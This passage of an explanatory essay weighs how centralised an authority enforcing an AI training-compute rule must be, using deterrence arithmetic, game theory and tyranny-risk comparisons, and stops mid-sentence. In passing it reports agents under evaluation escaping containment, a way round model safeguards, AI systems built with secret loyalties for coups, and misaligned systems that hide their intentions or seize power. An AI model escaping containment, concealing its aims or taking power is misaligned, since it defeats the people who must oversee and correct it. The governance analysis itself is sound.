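# The least concentrated authority capable of enforcing an AI safety rule: design options and their trade-offs

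## What is an enforcing authority, and when is it concentrated?

An AI safety rule is a limit on how people may build or use artificial intelligence, adopted to prevent serious harm. Some of those harms would cross borders, so governments, researchers and the heads of several AI companies have proposed rules that would apply in every country. Such a rule needs an enforcing authority, which is the body or bodies whose decisions make breaking the rule unprofitable or impossible. Developers can ignore the rule if the authority is weak, but whoever controls an authority strong enough to stop any developer on Earth could use that power for ends unrelated to safety. The problem is how widely states, agencies and private bodies can share this power before they can no longer enforce the rule.

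Under one hypothetical AI safety rule, no training run above 10^26 operations could start until an independent body had accepted its safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step, here the start of training. The rule's parts have precedents. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained above 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) foresees that national regulation may at some point require advance approval for frontier training runs, along with audits of data centres and independent evaluation during training.

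### What a frontier training run is

A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model. Computers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, measure how far each output is from its target, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A frontier training run produces a model among the most capable of its time. Engineers call the processing power a training run uses "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations.

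If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable round figure for data-centre chips sold since about 2023, it would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Thirty thousand such chips would need a little over three months. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so it uses specialised chips that carry out thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. The chips also need fast links because each one repeatedly uses results from the others. A run of this size therefore fills a large data centre and draws tens of megawatts of electricity for weeks or months, which gives an authority something to look for and some time to act.

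### Six functions

Suppose a company has its thirty thousand chips in place and wants to begin. Enforcing the rule would involve six functions, and the same body need not perform them all.

| Function | What it means under the example rule | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Fixing the threshold, deciding what a safety case must contain, accepting or rejecting each one | A treaty conference, a parliament, a technical agency |
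| Monitoring | Learning where large groups of chips are and what they are computing | Inspectors, cloud companies, intelligence services |
| Finding a breach | Ruling that a particular run started without an accepted safety case | A panel of experts, a court |
| Punishing | Imposing fines, withdrawing licences, or refusing the offender chips, cloud services and customers | Regulators, courts, groups of trading states |
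| Physically stopping | Cutting the power, disabling the chips or seizing the building | The host state's police, the data-centre operator |
| Hearing appeals | Reviewing a finding, a penalty or a stop, and reversing it if it was wrong | A court or tribunal independent of the other bodies |

Strictly speaking, only the middle four entries in the table are enforcement. The table also includes rule-setting and appeals because whoever controls either one can undo the rest. For example, a rule-setter can raise the threshold so that a run already in progress falls below it, and an appeal judge can order the power turned back on.

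The European Union already divides enforcement of its AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities generally enforce those on high-risk systems. The Union still has to coordinate with national authorities to take coercive measures on a member state's territory, so EU officials may find a breach without having their own staff to enter the premises.

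A US order of June 2026 divided enforcement quite differently. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody for 18 days. The government gave the order, and a private company carried out the shutdown. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say in it and no means of appeal. The order concerned finished models rather than a training run, but it is a rare case of a government switching off a frontier system, and it shows that later functions such as appeals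 can be missing when nobody has arranged them in advance.

Besides dividing the functions, a design has to connect the parties that hold them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that different parties already hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The present situation is therefore highly dispersed, but it could not enforce the example rule. Enforcement requires that an inspector's report oblige somebody to make a finding, and that the finding trigger a penalty or a stop.

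Not every function has to be international. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* lists four reasons for states to move an issue to the international level: harm that crosses borders, developers who move to wherever the rules are laxest, states' unequal capacity to govern, and the need for national systems to work together. These reasons strongly support a common threshold, since developers would have an incentive to build wherever the threshold was laxest if it differed between countries. But cutting the power to a building does not require an international body, because the local police can do it if their government wants them to.

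### Counting who can act and who can block

Concentration is better measured by counting independent parties than by counting the bodies involved. Six agencies that all answer to one president count as one party. The smallest acting group is the fewest independent parties whose agreement is enough to order enforcement. The smallest blocking group is the fewest whose refusal is enough to prevent it, so a single party with a veto is a blocking group of one.

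The smallest acting group can be small when the smallest blocking group is large, and vice versa, as two examples that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite from outside AI show. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. The smallest acting group for a stop is therefore one worker, while the smallest blocking group is the entire workforce, since every worker on the line would have to leave the cord alone to prevent a stop. This power counts as concentrated even though every worker has it, because the measure is how many people must agree before someone uses it, and one careless or malicious person is enough. Before a rocket launch, the controllers poll every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. The acting group for a launch is all the stations together, and the blocking group is any one of them.

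Both patterns can occur in the same body. Suppose five reviewers must unanimously accept a safety case before a run may start. One reviewer who refuses can keep the chips idle, so it takes only one person to hold a developer back. Now suppose the developer starts without permission, and the same five must unanimously order the power cut. One reviewer who refuses can keep the run going, so it takes all five to stop it. The members and the voting rule are the same in both cases, but disagreement blocks the run in the first and lets it continue in the second. Readers therefore learn very little from a proposal for decisions "by consensus" unless it specifies what happens when there is no consensus. If a decision needs more than one vote but fewer than all five, the number of reviewers needed to restrain the developer falls between one and five. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review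 covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions still open.

A small acting group makes abuse easier because few people need to be corrupted, frightened or mistaken, while a small blocking group makes paralysis easier because a rule-breaker needs only one ally to block enforcement. The June order had an acting group of one government, and no one could block it for users outside the United States.

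### "Capable" and "least concentrated"

Here, an authority counts as capable if it deters a breach or stops it before the harm is done. Deterrence works on a developer who expects to lose more by breaking the rule than by keeping it. An authority can stop even a developer who does not care about the penalty, but it has to act quickly. By the arithmetic above, it has a little over three months with thirty thousand chips, and about ten days with three hundred thousand. A tribunal that needs a year to rule on a breach is too slow to stop it, but may still deter developers who fear its punishment.

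Late enforcement matters more here than in most fields because a finished model is a file, and, as Biometric Update points out, nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control. Harm can also begin before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached Hugging Face's infrastructure. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires that people can intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. They add that a power to stop is only a claim if nobody has used or tested it. By that standard, an authority would have to rehearse a shutdown under observation before anyone could call it capable of one.

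An arrangement is least concentrated when sharing any of the six functions more widely would leave the authority unable to deter a breach or stop it in time. A designer can look for such an arrangement by starting with a single body that holds all six functions and sharing them out step by step, either by giving a function to another body or by requiring more parties to agree before anyone exercises it. After each step, the designer checks whether the authority can still deter or stop a breach.

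Several arrangements may well fit the definition. One might let a small inspectorate halt a suspicious run for two weeks but require many states to agree on any punishment. Another might give nobody the power to halt a run, and rely on trade penalties so heavy and certain that no company would risk them. In each case, it could be impossible to spread authority further and still enforce the rule, and the definition does not rank them. How far authority can be spread also depends on circumstances. For example, faster chips shorten the deadline, which leaves less time to reach agreement.

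### Three families of design

Centralisation is a matter of degree. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define it as governance of an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body. Its opposite is fragmentation, in which a patchwork of institutions works on the same issue but differs in scope, membership and often rules. Trade, under the World Trade Organization, is highly but not wholly centralised, while environmental treaties are much more fragmented. They argue that some fragmentation will always remain because there is no world government, and that a central body gains political weight but risks being slow and brittle. Their scale measures a whole regime, but each of the six functions can also be assessed separately, since a regime may well set its rule in one place and punish breaches in thirty.

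The amount of enforcement is a separate question from who holds the authority to enforce. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, puts it on its own scale, from robust monitoring and enforcement to minimal. Strong enforcement can make regulation more effective, but it is expensive and can slow innovation without providing the intended protection. Lighter enforcement may be enough in some settings, such as where companies know their own systems far better than any government auditor could.

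Taken together, the two scales give three families of design:

- In a centralised design, one international body holds most of the enforcement functions.
- In a federated design, national or regional authorities enforce a common rule and check one another.
- A minimal-enforcement design is an agreement that relies on transparency, reciprocity and self-interest, with little or no power to punish.

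Real institutions don't fit neatly into these categories. Schiff uses the EU's AI Act as his example of centralisation, and it is centralised compared with the sector-by-sector American approach. But its division of work between the AI Office and the national authorities shares much with the federated design. A central body can also be a minimal enforcer. An international panel that only publishes reports is centralised in form, but it has no power over a developer who ignores it.

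### The position in December 2026

No international body can stop a training run. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their task as assessing evidence and building shared agreement. In July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The treaty binds only the states that join it, whatever the organisation comes to do.

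Stronger bodies have been proposed, but most would fall well short of the full list of functions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These functions cover setting rules, monitoring and perhaps finding breaches, but not punishing or stopping them. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. *Look to the Skies* (Regroup Playbook) lists other governments' preferences, including a UN convention (Türkiye) and a framework convention (Singapore).

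On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* adds that he wants it within a year and has in mind compatible national approaches rather than a single world model. The newspaper describes the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

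The US and Chinese governments matter most, because developers in their countries build most of the leading models. In September they agreed to hold a forum for talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same report describes an understanding between him and President Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes it. Each government is currently a blocking group of one for a run on its own soil.

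Within countries, too, far more bodies can examine AI models than can stop them. Many governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually cannot forbid them. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies there have the power to act on their findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law, and outside the EU none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers. If a company began the example run tomorrow without a safety case, only the company itself, the operator of the data centre and the government of the country where the chips are located could halt it.

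## Why not give one body the power to enforce?

One way to close that gap would be to let a single international body halt a training run wherever the chips were. It could act quickly because it would not need anyone else's agreement, and no host government could shield a developer by refusing to cooperate. The main objection is that whoever controlled the body might use its power to set up a tyranny that nobody could remove.

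### The case for a single enforcer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some capability will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely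 that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom turns to strong enforcement because he argues that milder remedies would not work in every case. Governments could suppress a dangerous idea, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. They could restrict the materials, but not if these were already everywhere. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. The remaining options are policing thorough enough to intercept almost any individual and global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers send police or drones to investigate suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

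He also argues that governments may have to build these capacities before they know which technology will require them, because both would take years to set up and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He cites the Cold War as evidence that obvious danger does not guarantee cooperation, since the superpowers lived under the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

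*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* challenges the first step of the hypothesis, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it is not clear that technological development must continue. Bostrom's reasoning needs only a few such people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be at least some 8,000 people worldwide. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

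A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so the example rule fits the case Bostrom calls "safe first strike" more closely than the case of a lone fanatic. In a safe first strike, states have strong incentives to use a technology destructively, even though all of them would be better off if none did. Bostrom says AI might create such a situation. Watching citizens more closely would not solve it, because the danger comes from the states themselves. His argument therefore supports an authority that can bind states, but it does not justify making everyone wear a camera as long as dangerous AI still requires a large data centre.

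Even states may not always need to be forced to comply. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in his own name, imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so you might well hold back without being forced. The numbers are only illustrative. A government that did not believe in the danger would rush whatever its rival did, and an enforcer would be most useful against a government like that.

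Bostrom presents the need for stabilisation as one reason for stronger enforcement, but leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties give permission. A superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else would also satisfy his argument, which explains why an enforcer might need to be strong but gives no assurance about how it would behave.

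### Why a world tyranny might last

Dictatorships have usually ended, but in *The totalitarian threat* the economist Caplan (2008) explains why one might not. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He adds that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophes could easily help bring it about.

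In an earlier excerpt on Econlib (2005), he reasons that a totalitarian regime survives its founders only if the next leaders are still committed to it. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their commitment, because a country that cut itself off would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could close itself off without falling behind. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, Ilya Somin argues that ordinary citizens could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad.

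According to *Stable totalitarianism*, however, a regime would have to take several unlikely steps to reach that position. It would first need to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. An inspectorate for training runs would be far from such dominance, because it would have no army and free countries would still exist alongside the unfree ones. Caplan's argument is much stronger against a body that could overpower any state, and the example rule would require such a body only if a great power refused to comply and nothing milder could persuade it to.

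### Would a long pause need a police state?

In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on whether to pause AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. One opponent thought a global pause was unlikely to succeed, and that if it did, the machinery needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

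Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He describes three ways this could happen. Governments might openly adopt an indefinite ban, as they have for human cloning. They might extend a temporary ban, as when the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators might set a standard so strict that it works as a ban, which he thinks has happened with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

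The last possibility applies to the example rule, even though the rule bans nothing outright. If the reviewers of a safety case insisted on proof that a system was safe, a developer might never be able to start, since an AI system could hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet that standard within decades. A reviewing body could therefore impose an indefinite pause that no government had voted for.

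Maintaining the ban would get harder over time. Barnett compares countries that would break an AI ban to tax havens, which governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate because each haven profits from the others' restraint. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Training also gets cheaper. On one estimate of the brain's processing power, 10^24 operations could eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and in 2023 Barnett put their cost at about $1 million. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years, so even if a ban raised hardware costs by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Researchers would also keep finding ways to train with fewer operations, often in small projects, and stopping them would mean policing what scientists study and publish. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require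 a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain.

Barnett would accept even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the arguments for expecting one too abstract and too detached from evidence about real systems. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has since provided some of that evidence by showing that a developer can lose control of its systems, but it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

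In the comments, an opponent of a pause roughly estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny if enforcement worked, compared with a 1 to 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe from alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Another participant objected that "worked" could mean very different things, and that a new body with military powers that shut down chip production would be far more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. The first commenter had given the treaty some weight, but thought that effective enforcement would very likely need global governance. The estimate is a personal judgement that rests mostly on this assumption.

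The objector also asked what would happen if enforcement failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was mostly effective, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which was supposed to outlaw war, failed but still led to large changes. Treaties that made matters worse were much harder to find.

Another critic told Barnett that governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the last century. These facts show that totalitarianism is common enough to take seriously, but these people live under many separate governments, not the single world regime that Caplan fears. If the critic is right, a long ban is more likely to collapse than to produce a tyranny, and Barnett allows that his argument can instead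 be taken as a reason to think a pause is infeasible.

The strength of the police-state argument depends heavily on how long the rule has to hold back the same capability. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He thinks the surveillance needed to stop secret research on better methods would be much more frightening than anything needed to monitor chips. But he also thinks controls on compute alone could make a large coalition reasonably confident that nobody would build catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years. For a restriction of that length, the authority would mostly have to watch data centres, so the police-state argument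 is much weaker.

### Concentrated power without an enforcer

Unregulated development carries its own risk of tyranny. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey, and argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others use. Or a few officials could keep sole access to superhuman capabilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The paper argues that heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely plotters, and that established democracies would not be immune.

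If an enforcer also prevents some coups, its net tyranny risk is the risk it adds minus the risk it removes. A central body might require audits for secret loyalties, which Davidson and colleagues recommend. They also want developers to share frontier systems among several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A central body that merged all frontier development into one project would do the opposite, by giving its managers the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

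A coup could also make an AI catastrophe more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems might then take power for themselves.

### Keeping the regulator apart from the AI

A body that decides whether a training run may start does not need to own or operate the model. Carlsmith notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs without making them. Neither requires the industry to merge into a single company. Under a domestic version of the example rule, competing developers would each submit a safety case to a government reviewer, who would keep each developer's technical secrets from the others. A corrupt reviewer could block a rival or approve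 a dangerous run. Either would be serious, but the reviewer could not take control of the resulting model. Governments already have similar powers over many technologies.

This separation is harder to maintain between rival states because they lack a neutral third party. If an American developer had to submit its safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would expect the secrets in it to reach Beijing. China would have the same worry about its own developers' secrets reaching Washington. Carlsmith considers several solutions. The rivals could share all their technical knowledge, but then the leading country would give up its advantage. They could approve no runs at all, which would bring back the indefinite pause. A powerful enough country or coalition could also impose its own approval system on the rest without sharing secrets with them.

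Attempts to solve the trust problem can therefore make the regulator and the developer one body again, either as a joint project that holds all the knowledge or as a dominant state that enforces the rule with its own AI. Carlsmith worries most about enforcement through AI-powered military dominance, even by a democracy. He leaves room for better arrangements, such as AI-assisted checking of safety cases, more neutral evaluators, and several independent oversight bodies with sunset clauses. None of these proposals yet specifies who would review an American safety case on China's behalf.

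He also sees ways restraint could spread power. It would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI, and governments that doubt the alignment risk might still join to prevent one country from gaining military supremacy. But weak or uneven restraint could have the opposite effect if democracies slowed down while authoritarian states caught up. So a dispersed design can also add to the risk of tyranny.

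### Comparing the two risks

Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI catastrophe and a permanent world tyranny are equally bad. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe gives this some support, since it covers both human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. The numbers in this example are invented.

Let *p* be the percentage chance of an AI catastrophe without enforcement. A dispersed design removes 50 percent of that risk and adds 0.5 percentage points of tyranny risk. A central design removes 80 percent and adds 4 points. The combined risks are:

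- Dispersed design: 0.5*p* + 0.5
- Central design: 0.2*p* + 4

The central design is better than the dispersed design when 0.3*p* is greater than 3.5, which means the original AI risk, *p*, must exceed about 11.7 percent. At an original risk of 5 percent, the dispersed design leaves a combined risk of 3 percent, while the central design leaves 5 percent, the same as doing nothing. At an original risk of 20 percent, the dispersed design leaves 10.5 percent and the central design leaves 8 percent.

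In general, the break-even point is the extra tyranny risk of the central design divided by the extra share of AI risk that it removes. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Central design is better if the original AI risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.7% |
| Central design removes 90% of AI risk | 8.8% |
| Central design removes 60% | 35% |
| Dispersed design removes 30% | 7% |
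| Dispersed design removes 70% | 35% |
| Central design adds 2 points of tyranny risk | 5% |
| Central design adds 8 points | 25% |
| Dispersed design adds 2 points | 6.7% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as an AI catastrophe | 5.8% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 23.3% |

The break-even point rises steeply as the two designs get closer in effectiveness. If better monitoring let the dispersed design remove 70 percent of the risk, the central design would be only 10 percentage points more effective for the same extra 3.5 points of tyranny risk, and the break-even point would triple. It would also rise if coup attempts gave misaligned AI an opportunity. If each point of tyranny risk added half a point of AI risk, the break-even point would go from 11.7 to 17.5 percent.

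The estimates from the 2023 debate make the case against centralisation much stronger. If the central design added 30 points of tyranny risk and the other inputs stayed the same, the original AI risk would have to exceed 98 percent before centralisation was worthwhile. With an AI risk of 1 to 2 percent, even perfect central enforcement would be far worse than none. The dispersed design would still be slightly better than no enforcement, because in this example it breaks even at an original risk of only 1 percent.

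Someone who thinks AI risk is high could still reject a central body if it also ran the only frontier AI project. Suppose that running the project raised the risk of tyranny it added from 4 points to 8, while a body that only reviewed safety cases and prevented some coups added 2 points. AI risk would then have to be 25 percent to justify the first body, but only 5 percent to justify the second.

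## How much enforcement does a given rule need?

The comparison of the two designs assumed that dispersed enforcement would remove half of the AI risk. The actual share would depend on what the rule demands, what a developer or government could gain by breaking it, and how easily someone outside the agreement could do the forbidden work instead. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much enforcement the example rule would need.

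### Deterring a company

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice in which people weigh their gain against the punishment they expect. In the simplest version, a developer complies if:

chance of punishment × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

A one-in-four chance of a $4 million fine deters as much as a certain fine of $1 million. Raising a fine costs a government almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders takes inspectors and courts. A government can therefore save money by raising fines and catching fewer offenders, but only up to a point, because laws usually cap fines and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

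Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $70 billion would gain $2 billion by starting the example run without an accepted safety case. If the law caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models, the largest possible fine is $2.1 billion. The developer then complies only if it thinks the chance of punishment is at least about 95 percent. If it stood to gain $3 billion, even certain punishment would not deter it.

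Reaching 95 percent would be very hard. The authority has to discover the run, prove the breach and collect the fine. If these steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has to work more than 98 percent of the time. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how often fraud goes unnoticed by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that collapsed in 2002. These companies came under extra scrutiny afterwards, so existing frauds were more likely to be found. The results suggest that only a third of corporate frauds are found in normal times. At that rate, deterring a $2 billion gain would take a $6 billion fine, or nearly 9 percent of the developer's turnover. Thirty thousand chips are harder to hide than false accounts, so an authority might do much better than a third, but with fines capped at 3 percent of turnover it would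 still need to reach 95 percent.

Wrongful punishments weaken deterrence too. If a tribunal fined 5 percent of the developers that had followed the rule, breaking it could raise a developer's chance of a fine by at most 95 percentage points. The extra expected fine would be just under $2 billion, so cheating would still be slightly more profitable than complying, even if the tribunal punished every cheat.

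Stopping the run is more effective because it takes away the gain. Suppose the developer makes its $2 billion only if the run finishes, and the authority has an even chance of stopping it first. The expected gain falls to $1 billion, and a 48 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter the developer. If the developer also loses $500 million it has spent on a stopped run, a 36 percent chance of the fine is enough. With that loss included, if the authority could stop four runs in five, the expected gain would be zero and the developer would have no financial reason to start, even without a fine.

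An authority that can act within weeks can enforce a rule with modest fines, while one that needs a year to reach a decision depends almost entirely on the size and certainty of the penalty. This reasoning applies poorly to governments, which cannot be fined in the same way and may want a powerful AI system for reasons other than money.

### Reassuring or coercing a rival government

How much a government gains by breaking the rule depends partly on what its rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a common view that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, is a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Only the order of these scores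 matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. If this view were right, trust would not help, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still break the rule.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, and Carlsmith also doubts it. His two-country example puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if you rush alone, 60 percent if the rival wins and 10 percent if both hold back. Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on how much you value the world that survives. Suppose, using invented values, that survival is worth 1 to you under your own country's order, 0.7 under a shared order and 0.4 under the rival's. Carlsmith gives no figures for a race in which both rush, so assume each side is equally likely to win, with a 50 percent risk of extinction if you win and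 60 percent if the rival does. The table gives the expected value to you of each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | Average of 0.50 and 0.16 = 0.33 |

You do best by matching your rival, whether it holds back or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, holding back is better if you think there is at least a 57 percent chance that the rival will do the same. Inspectors with no power to punish might provide that much confidence by showing each government what the other's data centres were doing.

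Carlsmith warns that a government that rushes because it assumes its rival will rush may bring about the race it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a state can influence its opponent's choice.

The incentives might favor restraint even more than in a stag hunt. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects could be more dangerous than one, since either might lose control of its systems. In the example, the average chance of survival when both rush is 45 percent. If the second project's rushing cut this to less than about 22 percent, you would do better to hold back even if your rival rushed.

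But all of this assumes that both governments believe rushing is dangerous. A government values survival under its own order at 1, so rushing alone is worth its chance of surviving. Mutual restraint is worth 0.63. A government that puts the risk of rushing alone below 37 percent will therefore want to rush even if it trusts its rival completely. Reassurance cannot change that, so the agreement has to coerce it into restraint.

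Enforcement could require a great deal of coercion. A government that put the risk at 20 percent would value rushing alone at 0.80, which is 0.17 more than restraint. By Becker's inequality, the expected punishment must be at least 0.17 to deter it. If the government saw only a one-in-three chance of being punished, the penalty would have to be 0.51, more than half the value it places on surviving under its own order. It is hard to think of a trade sanction that would hurt a great power that much.

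The punishment would also have to come in time. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would provide one. If it did, the winner could ignore any later penalty, so other states would have to stop the project before it finished.

The 37 percent line depends on how much a government values a shared order. If it valued one at 0.9 instead of 0.7, it would need coercion only if it put the risk below 19 percent. At 0.5, the line would rise to 55 percent, and even a government that accepted Carlsmith's estimate of 50 percent would need coercion. An agreement that gave its members a generous share of AI's benefits could therefore work with a weaker enforcer. Persuasive evidence of danger would have a similar effect, because it would move governments from needing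 coercion to needing only reassurance.

### When one hold-out defeats the rule

An agreement that persuaded or deterred nearly everyone might still not be enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own plot. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one careless resident can flood the whole island however high the others build. He called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten the whole world wherever anyone built it. (He is not the Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) If he is right, the example rule is also a weakest-link good.

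Some other rules are much less fragile. If thirty countries report their AI accidents and one does not, engineers can still learn from the thirty.

Even under a weakest-link rule, a country matters only if somebody there could do the damage. At the speed assumed earlier, three hundred chips would need about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a country with only that many could refuse to sign without much effect. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to comply. But he stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. An authority could monitor 99 percent of the world's chips and still fail if the other 1 percent were enough for a dangerous run.

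If anyone did complete such a run, coverage would have to become much wider. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a single group of only a few chips can run it afterwards. A developer also could not easily prove that it had deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody has yet found a way to verify that all of them are gone. An authority that missed the training run would have to watch very small groups of chips, possibly for as long as the model remained dangerous.

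### How soon a small project catches up

A project that is too small to matter today may not stay that way. Suppose the leading developers pause while a project outside the agreement carries on. As training methods and data improve, it will reach the paused leaders' level after:

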